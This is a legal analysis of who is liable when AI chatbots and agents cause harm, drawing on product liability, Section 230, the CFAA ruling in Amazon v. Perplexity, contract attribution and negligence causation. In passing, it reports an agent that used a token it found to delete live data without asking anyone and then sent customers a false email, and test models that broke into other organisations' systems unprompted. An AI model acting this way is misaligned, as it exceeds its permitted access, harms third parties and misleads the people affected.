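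Warnings to users have carried more weight in the United States than they did in Munich. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it falsely told him that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT had warned the journalist that it could be wrong, and a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the answer as fact. The journalist had also checked the answer and did not believe it, whereas in Munich anyone who searched for the publisher might have seen the overview.

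### Information outside product liability

Product liability law is attractive to injured people because they must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product, and recital 13 lists AI systems as an example. But the same recital says that information is not a product, so product liability rules should not apply to the content of digital files, such as e-books, or to "the mere source code of software".

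The exclusion follows the approach of the EU's Court of Justice in *Krone* (2021), decided under the previous directive. An Austrian newspaper printed a herbalist's advice to treat rheumatic pain with grated horseradish, but it said to leave the horseradish on for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader kept the dressing on her ankle for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The Court held that the newspaper was not a defective product because the advice was a service, the newspaper was only its medium, and the mistake did not concern the newspaper's presentation or intended use. The reader could still try to prove fault under other rules.

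If a chatbot gave the same advice, its manufacturer could argue that the answer is information and the software only the medium. The reader could reply that a newspaper works properly when it prints what its contributor wrote, whereas a chatbot composes the advice itself, so a dangerous answer may be a malfunction of the software. The recital supports both arguments because it includes AI systems and excludes information but does not mention the text that AI systems generate. Recitals only guide interpretation, however, and the Directive's binding definition of a product includes software without an exception for information.

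American courts have drawn a similar line. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill and needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia to choose which mushrooms to eat. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that strict product liability covers the physical book but not the ideas and expression in it. The court feared that the threat of liability without fault would discourage people from sharing ideas. It also held that a publisher has no general duty to investigate whether its books are accurate.

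The court had to contend with earlier decisions that treated aeronautical charts as products. In *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981), a plane crashed on its approach to Las Vegas. The pilots' chart gave correct figures but showed the approach in two drawings at different scales, which could mislead a pilot reading it at a glance. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), the error came from the government's landing procedure, but the chart's publisher was still liable. It had gone beyond republishing the government's text by turning it into a picture and presenting the picture as complete. This resembles the Munich court's view that a company which reworks its sources makes something of its own, although the legal basis is different.

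*Winter* distinguished the charts as highly technical tools, comparable to a compass, whereas a book on how to use a compass would be expression. The court added that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also be a product. The mushroom encyclopedia and the charts both gave people false or misleading information that they acted on, but they differ in how much judgement the user is expected to exercise. Generated text can resemble either, since a chatbot may discuss foraging in general or tell somebody that the mushroom in a photograph is safe.

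### Text as part of a product

This distinction was at issue in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a chatbot. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character Technologies' app. She sued the company, its founders and Google, alleging among other things that the app was defectively designed. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of the claims to proceed.

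The order treats the app as a product where the claims arise from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included failing to confirm users' ages and giving users no way to exclude indecent content. Conway also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. The defendants argued that users have a right to receive that output, but in her view they had not explained why words that a language model strings together are speech.

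The order gives limited guidance on generated text. Conway assumed that Garcia's allegations were true, as courts do at that stage, and did not declare any particular sentence defective. The distinction between the app and its expression is also hard to apply when a design choice causes harm through words. A missing age check is a feature of the app. Training a model to keep users talking is also a design choice, but its only visible result is the conversation. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning.

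### Platform immunity in the United States

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act says that nobody may treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information supplied by another "information content provider", which means anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. A forum is therefore generally immune from liability for its users' posts but not for its own.

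A model's developer can argue that the text derives from the user's prompt and from other people's writing. This argument is strongest when the system repeats a passage from a web page. It is weak for the Munich overview, because the most damaging claim appeared on none of the linked pages. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that a website loses its section 230 immunity if it contributes materially to the content's unlawfulness. At oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI which generates poetry or polemics goes beyond choosing or digesting content and would not be protected. The Supreme Court decided the case without ruling on section 230.

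The immunity matters less if the claim is about design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed, which they said had encouraged their sons to drive dangerously fast. The Ninth Circuit let the claim proceed because it concerned Snap's duty as a product designer and did not treat the company as a publisher. American claimants therefore have a reason to attribute harm to an app's design even when the harm came through text, but they then have to overcome the exception for ideas and expression.

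### Text written for a machine

In all these cases, people read something and believed it, or might have. The delete command at step 4 of the deletion case has no such reader. The Munich court asked what a reasonable audience would understand a text to mean, but the command goes to the cloud provider's software and contains no claim that could be true or false. Defamation and misrepresentation therefore fit the command poorly, although they fit the email at step 8 well.

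The command is also not information in the sense used in *Krone* and *Winter*, because nobody weighs it before acting on it. In *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000), a company sold software that generated buy and sell signals for currency traders, who were to follow them without exercising any judgement. The US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held that these instructions were not protected speech, since they worked like commands to a machine. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the same court accepted that computer code is speech, because programmers read it, but allowed the government more freedom to regulate what the code does when it runs.

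The EU's directive makes a similar distinction. It excludes mere source code, but its recital describes software as capable of causing damage "through its execution". It also counts a digital manufacturing file as a product if it holds the information a machine such as a 3D printer needs to make an object automatically. The delete command also controls a machine, but it makes no object, so it would not qualify as a manufacturing file.

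A claimant in the deletion case may not need to classify the command. The agent as a whole is software, so the claimant can argue that it was defective because it sent a destructive command without asking anyone. The classification matters more when text leaves the system that produced it. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a script that tidies up old files, saves it, and runs it a week later on another computer, where it deletes the wrong ones. The chatbot's developer can argue that the script is source code that the user chose to run. The user can answer that a script which deletes the wrong files is a faulty tool, closer to a bad chart than to a bad book. An approval prompt in a harness raises the same difficulty, because it shows the delete command to a person just before the command runs.

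## When an AI agent operates a computer, who does the law say acted?

Liability under anti-hacking law depends on who entered a computer and whether they had permission, so a court need not decide whether the delete command is a statement, a product or information. On 4 August 2026, in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit became the first federal appeals court to apply such a law to an AI agent. It held that when a shopper sends an agent to Amazon's website, the shopper accesses Amazon's computers and the company behind the agent probably does not. Contract law, which has had rules for automated dealing since the 1990s, also tends to attribute the agent's actions to the user, but for different reasons.

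### How Comet shops on Amazon

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet, which runs on the user's own computer as Google Chrome does. Comet has an optional agent, the Assistant, which can find and buy things on websites. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) and a brief by a digital rights group, EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), describe the same sequence:

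1. The user asks the Assistant to find a product on Amazon.
2. The browser requests a page from Amazon's servers and displays it.
3. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
4. AI systems on those servers work out what to do next and send back an instruction.
5. The Assistant carries out the instruction on the displayed page, for example by clicking a button.
6. The browser sends Amazon whatever request the click produces, and the cycle repeats.

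The model runs on Perplexity's computers, while most of the harness runs on the user's. Perplexity's servers produce the tool call and the user's machine executes it, so Amazon receives requests only from the user's browser. According to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back*, Amazon's expert conceded that Perplexity's computers sent Amazon no direct requests. The Assistant cannot log in to an Amazon account by itself, and the user has to authorise each purchase.

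### The March injunction

Browsers identify themselves to websites with a short line of text called a user-agent string. According to HaystackID's summary of Amazon's complaint, Comet used the same string as Chrome, so Amazon could not easily tell the Assistant from a person. Amazon wanted agents to identify themselves, which would have let it block them. It tried technical blocks, but Perplexity released an update that got around them. Amazon then sent a letter demanding that Perplexity stop, and sued in November 2025.

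It sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking statute, and a similar California law. The CFAA punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, or beyond what they are authorised to access, and thereby obtains information. It is a criminal law, but a company that has lost at least $5,000 within a year can also sue under it.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is ongoing. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that she found "strong evidence" of unauthorised access, barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and ordered Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data they had obtained. In her view, the users' permission could not replace Amazon's. The order never took full effect because the Ninth Circuit suspended it about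 a week later while it considered Perplexity's appeal (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

### What the two sides argued

Perplexity argued that accessing a computer means getting into it, and that none of its machines had got into Amazon's. It said any intention to reach the password-protected pages was the user's, who had asked for the task. Perplexity compared the Assistant to the browser feature that fills in a person's address at a checkout, according to ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026).

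Amazon replied that an autofill feature does not decide where to go next. It argued that Perplexity's servers sent the Assistant instructions for navigating the shop, so the Assistant's actions were Perplexity's. At the hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested a third description, according to a Reuters report carried by Stockopedia: perhaps "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then goes in. He added that much of the case depended on finding the right analogy.

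Groups that were not parties to the case filed amicus briefs to advise the court. EFF, joined by Mozilla and others, argued that Chesney had misunderstood the technology by treating Comet as one agent on Perplexity's servers. It also warned that if developers were liable for what users access with their software, websites could forbid password managers and screen readers. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute were concerned about journalists and researchers who study online platforms with automated tools that volunteers let into their accounts.

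On Amazon's side, the News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents more than 2,200 American publishers, argued that Perplexity operates the bot and runs it on its own servers. It said that subscribers cannot pass on their access to a third party that the website has expressly refused, and that a bot posing as a human reader obtains its access by deception. Publishers sell advertisements and subscriptions on the basis that people are reading, so they need to be able to turn bots away.

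The two briefs describe different parts of the agent, which is why they seem to contradict each other about where it runs. EFF means the browser software that clicks, and the publishers mean the AI systems that choose what to click. EFF itself accepts that those systems determine the "appropriate actions". The parties could therefore agree on where every screenshot went and still disagree about where the agent was.

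### Why the court chose the user

The appeal court took its definition of access from *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which the Supreme Court described access as entering a computer system or a part of one, such as a file or database. The appeal court then considered whether Perplexity might have entered by communicating with Amazon's servers itself or by using the Assistant as a tool.

The court rejected the first possibility on the facts, and credited EFF with the clearest account of the system. On the second, it began with the statute's word "whoever". It cited a definition, quoted in McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, that includes individuals, companies, partnerships and similar bodies. However advanced the Assistant might be, the court wrote, it is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The court concluded that the user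 accesses Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help, and that Perplexity did not gain entry merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.

The reading of "whoever" excludes the Assistant but not Perplexity, because the definition expressly includes companies. If a tool entered Amazon's computers, some person used it to enter, and both the user and Perplexity helped direct this one. The user chose the shop and the task, while Perplexity's servers determined the clicks. The deciding factors between them were the route of the messages and the user's role in starting the task.

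The court supported its choice with the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity's access to Amazon were a crime, its users might be criminally liable for helping, and the court doubted that Congress intended that. It also described the CFAA's purpose as stopping people from breaking into computers, which is quite different from shopping with an account holder's consent.

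The California claim failed for the same reason, though the reasoning is harder to follow. California's statute also covers *causing* a computer to be accessed, and its definition of access includes instructing a computer or causing input to it. Perplexity's instructions seem to cause input to Amazon's servers through the user's browser. The court acknowledged the broader definition, but said the question was still who accessed the computer or caused the access, and that this was the user. It did not explain in any detail why Perplexity could not also have caused the access.

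### Power Ventures and BrandTotal

Chesney had relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision. Power Ventures ran a website that gathered people's social media accounts onto one page. With its users' permission, it logged in to Facebook and sent promotional messages to their friends, and it continued after Facebook told it to stop. The court held the company liable under the CFAA. It compared the company to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and arrives at the bank with a shotgun. The bank can refuse to let that person in, even though the friend gave permission to open the box.

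That comparison helps Amazon, which had told Perplexity to stay out. But the judges in 2016 focused on whether Power Ventures had authorisation and largely assumed that the company itself was accessing Facebook. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) explains that this left the 2026 panel free to examine access separately. Power Ventures' own systems had also acted on Facebook without going through a user's machine.

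In *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), a federal trial court in California held that a browser extension was not accessing Meta's servers when it collected data Meta had already sent to the user. The Ninth Circuit accepted that the Assistant does more than this, since it moves around the shop and presses buttons. The Assistant therefore fell between the two precedents. It was nearly as active as Power Ventures but connected to the website in the same way as BrandTotal.

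| Software | What contacted the website | What the software did | Who accessed the website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power Ventures' service | The company's own systems | Gathered data and sent messages | The company |
| BrandTotal's extension | The user's browser | Collected data the user had already received | Not the company |
| Comet's Assistant | The user's browser, on instructions from Perplexity's servers | Searches and shops | Probably the user |
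| An agent hosted by its developer | The developer's servers | Searches and shops | Undecided |

### The limits of the ruling

The word "probably" appears in the table because the court was deciding whether Amazon was likely to win, on the evidence so far. It sent the case back to Chesney for further proceedings. On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, as FindLaw (2026) reported. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

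The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." They limited their holding to the meaning of access in this statute and to the Assistant's dealings with Amazon's website. They left open whether Perplexity might be liable for the Assistant's actions in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence. Because they found no access by Perplexity, they did not need to decide whether it had authorisation.

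According to a footnote, Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Those terms bind Amazon's customers, and PPC Land reports that Amazon has acknowledged Perplexity is not a party to them. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* points out that the rules on agents are addressed to customers who use or allow one. Amazon's clearest remaining claim may therefore be against its customers. Mike Masnick of the website Techdirt, whom HaystackID cites, compared such a claim to the record industry's lawsuits against music fans.

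The court's ruling was meant partly to keep users from being accomplices, but it has the awkward result of making them the principals. They are probably safe from the CFAA, because they have valid passwords and *Van Buren* makes it difficult to turn a breach of a website's rules into a computer crime. They are less safe from a claim for breach of contract, or from having Amazon close their accounts.

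### An agent on the developer's servers

If Perplexity moved the browser to its own data centre and showed the shopper a video of it, Perplexity's computers, not the shopper's, would contact Amazon's. The shopper would still type the same request and receive the same parcel. OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, worked roughly this way.

Law firms advising AI companies expect the route of a request to matter. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) warns that agents carry more risk if they don't use the customer's computer as a relay, and Wilson Sonsini advises developers to avoid direct connections between their systems and other companies' websites. If access means entry, it makes some sense to check whose machine made the connection. The route is also easier to prove than how much control somebody had. But the test gives developers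 a reason to pass requests through customers' laptops purely for legal protection, even though this doesn't make the agent any more the customer's.

Copyright law offers a precedent for the opposite view. In comments published with McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, recalls the *Cablevision* case, about a television company whose customers could record programmes on the company's equipment. The court held that the customers made the copies, because they pressed the button. By that reasoning, a shopper who directs a hosted agent to Amazon might still be the one who accesses it. Goldman also recalls *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), which Ticketmaster won against a company that supplied ticket-buying software to brokers. As Goldman understands the facts, the brokers ran the software themselves, but RMG relayed their requests through many internet addresses to make them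 harder for Ticketmaster to block. Goldman suspects that courts will look for a point at which a supplier does enough to become the actor, and that nobody can yet say where that point is.

The Ninth Circuit mentioned that the developer's degree of control might change the result. Control is separate from the route, and the two can conflict. A hosted agent might do exactly what the user types, while an agent on the user's laptop might get every decision from its developer's servers.

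In the deletion case, the user's control over the agent is harder to establish than the route its command took. If the harness runs on the user's computer, the ruling suggests that the user accessed the cloud provider, even though a model elsewhere wrote the delete command. But Comet's users had told the Assistant to go to Amazon, whereas the user in the deletion case set a task, and the agent found a token and chose to contact the provider with it. That makes it much less natural to say that this user *intentionally* accessed the provider's computers. A claim against anyone would also be harder because the token was valid and the provider's system accepted it.

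### When nobody gave the instruction

In July 2026, models that AI companies were testing entered other organisations' computer systems without anyone telling them to. The company that had made the model was also using it, so there was no customer, comparable to the Amazon shopper, to whom it could attribute the entry.

Yet the Ninth Circuit's reasoning does not automatically make the company liable, because the CFAA requires intentional access. If the model is a tool and not a person, any intention has to come from the people running it, and they intended to run a test. During the Amazon hearing, Judge John Hinderaker asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" Under the court's eventual reading of "whoever", a yes would not help a prosecutor, because a model that meant to break in would still not be a person who can commit the offence.

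On Davidson's account, starting the test might be enough to make the intrusion the company's act even if the company did not intend it, as with the naval officer who only wanted tea. The CFAA is stricter because it requires the access itself to be intentional, so an intrusion can be the company's act in Davidson's sense without being a crime by the company.

The case of Robert Morris shows roughly where the difference lies. In 1988 Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer and spread much faster than he expected, crashing many machines. He was not at the keyboard of any of them. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, holding that prosecutors had to prove he intended the access but not the damage. The entries were his because he had designed the program to get into other people's computers. A developer that gives a model a general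 goal and is surprised by how the model pursues it has not designed it to break in, though claiming surprise becomes less convincing each time the same thing happens.

A negligence claim doesn't require intent to enter, so it fits the July intrusions better than a hacking charge does. It depends on what precautions the company should have taken and how far its liability extends. Insurers apply the wording of their own policies.

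### The agent as an excuse

In the Amazon case, both sides treated the Assistant as an instrument and disagreed only about whose instrument it was. A company could go further and argue that an AI system is responsible for itself, as Air Canada suggested about its chatbot. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces consumer protection law, has refused to treat AI agents as independent actors.

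This matters because the statute that the FTC enforces applies to persons, partnerships and corporations. If the agent in the deletion case counted as an independent actor, its deployer could argue that the agent had deceived the customers at step 8 and that the statute does not cover agents. The false email would then have no legally responsible sender. Denying the agent that status removes this excuse, but it does not settle whether the FTC should pursue the deployer, the developer or both. A chairman's view also does not bind the courts.

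### Contracts made by machines

Contract law reached a similar position earlier, because businesses were already letting computers place orders with one another. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is a 1999 model statute that every US state except New York has adopted. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start or answer a transaction without a person reviewing it. Two electronic agents can form a binding contract even if nobody on either side knew the terms. When Comet orders a kettle for a shopper and Amazon's system accepts the order, the shopper and Amazon have a contract.

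The word "agent" is misleading here. A human agent, such as an estate agent, is a separate person with limited authority, and an agent who exceeds it may fail to bind the client. In their official comments, the drafters describe an electronic agent as a tool with no will of its own, and say that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for its results. They foresaw that artificial intelligence might one day produce programs that act autonomously and not just automatically, and left courts to adapt the definition.

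The comments also say that an electronic record is attributable to the person operating or programming the machine, never to the machine. A business with its own ordering software is both operator and programmer. With Comet, the shopper is the operator and Perplexity is the programmer. The shopper is the natural choice, since they want the kettle and pay for it, but the comments do not say so.

The statute lets a person who types the wrong quantity into a website cancel the order if the site offered no chance to correct the error and the person promptly reports it and returns the goods. This protection covers only a mistake that an individual makes when dealing with somebody else's machine. If a shopper's own agent orders ten kettles instead of one, the shopper has made no such mistake and has to rely on the general law of mistake.

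### Whose mistake was it?

Singapore's highest court considered that law in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, on which B2C2 traded through a program with almost no human involvement. In April 2017, Quoine's own trading software lost access to outside price data because of an oversight, and the exchange ran short of orders. Quoine's system then classed some customers as having too little collateral and automatically sold their holdings. The only remaining counterparty was B2C2's program, which had a fallback price of 10 bitcoins for one ether, another cryptocurrency. That was roughly 250 times the market price of about 0.04 bitcoins. B2C2 thus sold some 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoins.

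Quoine cancelled the trades the next day and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the customers on the other side would never have knowingly agreed to such a price. Under the law of unilateral mistake, this argument usually succeeds only if the other party knew about the mistake. No human at B2C2 knew about the trades as they happened, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted.

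The majority considered what B2C2's programmer knew from the time he wrote the program until the contracts were made. The program was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, so its behaviour expressed what he had decided beforehand. He had set the fallback price to protect B2C2 if market data ran out. The court accepted that he had not expected anyone to trade at that price by mistake, so the contracts stood.

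Lord Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Such a trader would obviously have thought that something had gone badly wrong. Lord Mance thought a business should not be able to keep a windfall merely because its computer could not detect the error.

The majority's method is difficult to apply to a language model. The people who trained the model did not decide in advance what it would offer for ether, and the shopper who wrote the instruction knew even less about how it would respond. The trial judge in *Quoine* had compared B2C2's software to a kitchen blender, and expressly excluded computers that might be said to have minds of their own. Mance's test works better here because it does not require anyone to have foreseen the trade, but it gives traders less certainty that a completed deal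 will stand.

The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), from the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), takes effect only where a country enacts it. It lets the parties to a contract agree on how to attribute what an automated system does. If they have not agreed, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry it out, which suggests that the shopper acted, not Perplexity. Under a provision that countries can leave out, the other party may not rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

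This separates two matters that the majority in *Quoine* had to settle together. The action remains the user's, but the other side cannot always take advantage of it. For example, a seller should suspect an error if a household account orders ten thousand kettles, but has no reason to if it orders two.

In the deletion case, the rule would probably not help the deployer in a dispute with the cloud provider over their hosting contract. The deployer could argue that it was using the agent to fix software, not to delete data, and could not have expected the deletion. But the provider's system received a valid token and a well-formed request, and customers delete storage volumes every day. The provider could treat the deletion as the deployer's own instruction unless something about the request should have made it suspicious.

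## How far along the chain of consequences does liability run?

A contract determines who pays only among the people who made it. In the deletion case, the customers who lost their bookings have no contract with the company that trained the model, so they would have to sue it in tort, most likely for negligence. They would need to prove that the company owed them a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused a loss of a kind it should have foreseen. Courts use several tests to decide which consequences of carelessness a defendant must pay for.

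### A pharmacist approves the wrong dose

Suppose a developer carelessly skips a round of tests before releasing a program that recommends drug doses. A hospital uses the program, and it recommends 50 milligrams for a patient who needs 5. A pharmacist approves the dose without noticing the error, a nurse gives it, and the patient's kidneys fail.

Under the but-for test, carelessness is a cause of harm if the harm would not have happened without it. If the skipped tests would have revealed the fault, the developer would have fixed it and the patient would be well, so the developer's carelessness was a cause. The pharmacist's carelessness was also a cause if a careful pharmacist would have rejected the dose. The but-for test gives no basis for choosing between them. The developer's carelessness is ruled out as a cause only if skipping the tests made no difference, perhaps because no reasonable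 test would have found the fault, or because the pharmacist had misread the chart and would have ordered 50 milligrams anyway.

The but-for test can clear everyone when several people are careless at once. Suppose instead that an excess of 20 milligrams or more harms the patient. The program recommends 10 milligrams too many, the hospital's outdated record of the patient's weight adds another 10, and the pharmacist rounds the dose up by 10 more while approving it. If any one of these errors had been avoided, the excess would still have been 20, so the party responsible for each error can truthfully say that the patient would have been harmed anyway. English courts can then ask whether each party materially contributed to the damage, and all three could be liable. Mishcon de Reya explain that this test applies where several careless parties contribute to a single harm and no contribution was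 necessary or sufficient by itself.

*Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002) went further for workers who developed a cancer after several employers exposed them to asbestos. Nobody could show which exposure had caused the disease, so the court accepted proof that an employer had materially increased the risk. A dosing program could raise a similar problem. If it makes a certain error once in 10,000 recommendations even after careful testing, and carelessness raises the rate to 1.5 in 10,000, only a third of the errors are due to carelessness, so no patient can show that carelessness probably caused the error in their case. English courts have rarely extended *Fairchild* beyond asbestos.

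Foreseeability limits liability even when causation is clear. The defendant need not have foreseen the exact sequence of events, only harm of the same general kind, so the outcome may depend on how the court describes what happened. A defendant can easily foresee that a dosing program will recommend a dangerous dose, but much less easily that it will mistake a ward number for a dose. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, expects injured people to describe the risk in general terms and AI developers to stress the particular chain of events. Anscombe and Davidson would accept both as descriptions of the same event, but a court has to choose between them. The legal scholars Gabriel Weil and Maarten Herbosch, whom Abungu discusses, both favour the general description.

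The pharmacist's approval raises a further problem, because a later human act can break the chain between the first person's carelessness and the harm. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the best-known account in *Causation in the Law* (1959). If someone drops a lit cigarette in dry bracken and a breeze fans the flames into a forest fire, that person caused the fire. But if the flames are dying and a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, the stranger caused it. On this account, a later act breaks the chain if it is free, deliberate and informed, and whoever does it intends the result.

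A pharmacist who overlooks the extra zero is not informed, so the approval leaves the chain intact, whereas one who notices the error and approves the dose to harm the patient breaks it. A pharmacist who clicks through a warning out of habit is a harder case. Hart and Honoré's account would leave the chain intact, since the pharmacist meant no harm, but courts sometimes hold that very careless conduct breaks it. They are less willing to if the defendant was supposed to guard against the later act. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator left a customer's house unlocked while he went out for wallpaper, and had to pay for what a thief took. A developer whose program produces a warning for every second prescription might likewise struggle to blame the pharmacist for ignoring one.

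In the deletion case, nobody approves the command. Only the model's output comes between the developer's work and the erasure, and a court would have to decide whether that output is more like the breeze, which leaves the chain of causation intact, or the stranger's act, which breaks it.

### The Taskforce's answer in English law

In its final legal statement of 7 July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce chose a third comparison, likening an autonomous AI system to a child (Mandagere, *You could be liable for not using AI*, 2026). A child's act, even a deliberate one, usually does not break the chain of causation. There was also a practical reason for this view, because if the system's act did break the chain, there might be nobody left to hold responsible (Freshfields, *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026).

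The Taskforce thinks it "highly likely" that a developer, a deployer or both would be liable for harm an AI system causes while acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* concludes that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable.

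However, autonomy can help either side. It makes a particular output harder to predict, which favours the developer, but it also makes it easier to foresee that something will go wrong with nobody there to stop it. The word "kind" reconciles the exception with the Taskforce's own definition of AI, because if unpredictable output were enough to escape liability, everything that met the definition would be exempt. A developer would now find it hard to claim that an agent deleting live data is an unforeseeable kind of act, because the PocketOS deletion made national news.

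According to Freshfields, the Taskforce compared the developer of a misused AI system to a knife manufacturer, which is not usually liable when a criminal stabs somebody. A developer or deployer is likewise unlikely to be liable for a criminal's misuse unless the system was obviously dangerous, or they could and should have prevented the misuse. The more general the system's purpose, the more extreme the circumstances must be for them to be liable.

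Developers of general-purpose models are less likely to be liable for harm from uses they could not foresee, but they may owe a duty when both the use and the harm are foreseeable. Mandagere relates this to *Raine v OpenAI*, a Californian case in which the claimants allege that ChatGPT encouraged a user's suicidal thoughts. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than a hundred times.

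In a Taskforce example much like the pharmacist's, the developer of a program that interprets medical scans may owe patients a duty if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely, harmful and hard for radiologists to detect. A human check therefore protects a developer less when people tend to miss the program's mistakes. A&O Shearman's *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law* adds that sending out software updates could support a duty of care, because the developer may appear to have assumed responsibility.

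An employer is normally liable for an employee's negligence at work even if the employer was careful. This is called vicarious liability, and it requires a second person who committed a tort. AI systems are not legal persons, so the Taskforce concluded that nobody can be vicariously liable for them. If the pharmacist carelessly chooses the wrong dose, the hospital is vicariously liable, but it would not be vicariously liable for the same mistake by a program that replaced the pharmacist.

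Some defendants can be liable under another doctrine, the non-delegable duty. A hospital owes this duty to its patients, so it remains responsible even if it gives the work to someone else. The Taskforce's example is an NHS trust that buys a diagnostic tool and uses it on patients. The trust cannot escape liability by blaming the tool's developer, and according to Mishcon de Reya it can be liable even if it was not negligent in allowing the tool's use. Employers have a similar duty to provide a safe system of work. A company that manages car-rental bookings has no established duty of this kind.

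Causation may be hard to prove because nobody can see why a model produced a given output. The Taskforce expects experts to fill some gaps by experiment. They could, for instance, run the dosing program many times on the same patient's record. If the developer should have recorded the inputs but did not, a court can view the claimant's evidence generously. The Court of Appeal did this in *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), where an employer had not measured the noise it exposed a worker to. Mandagere reports that the Taskforce also thinks AI's opacity might lead a court to relax the test for causation, as in *Fairchild*.

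A claimant's own carelessness can reduce the damages but cannot defeat the claim. Someone who follows an AI-planned driving route they know is hazardous, when a safer one is available, would probably receive less.

These rules help less with the lost bookings than with the overdose. English negligence law compensates purely financial losses only in limited circumstances, chiefly where the defendant took on responsibility to the claimant. The Taskforce expects contracts to be the main way of allocating liability within an AI supply chain. A customer would claim against the rental firm, the firm against its software supplier, and the supplier against the developer or cloud provider, until one of them reaches a contract that limits liability.

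England also has strict liability for defective products, under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, but the Taskforce thinks it will mostly apply to AI built into physical goods. The Taskforce wrote that where nobody was at fault, "the risk of harm lies where it falls". The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is reviewing whether the Act should cover software.

### The Product Liability Directive

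The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers software, whether it runs on the buyer's device or the supplier's servers, and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. The directive, which replaces one from 1985, makes a manufacturer liable, even without negligence, if a product lacked the safety that the public is entitled to expect and the defect caused damage. It excludes information, which leaves the status of generated text uncertain, but the dosing program is clearly software. Free and open-source software made outside commercial activity is exempt, though a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

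If the developer bought the model inside the dosing program from another company, the patient may be able to sue both. The manufacturer of a defective component is liable alongside the manufacturer of the whole product, and the injured person can claim the full amount from either. Components include related services, which are digital services that a product needs for one of its functions, such as live traffic data for a navigation system, but not internet access. The product's manufacturer is liable for a faulty service only if it supplied the service or agreed to its integration, and making a connection technically possible does not count as agreement. A developer might therefore not be liable for a faulty tool that a user had connected to an agent.

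The directive also extends the manufacturer's responsibility beyond the sale. Manufacturers can usually defend themselves by showing that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. They cannot do so if the defect came from software or a related service within their control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A product remains within a manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates, as is the case for almost every commercial AI system. Under recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm caused by that behaviour.

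The hospital is not a manufacturer merely because it uses the program. It can become one by substantially modifying the program and putting the new version into service, or by developing a program for its own use. The deployer of an agent may also become a manufacturer if it builds its own harness around somebody else's model.

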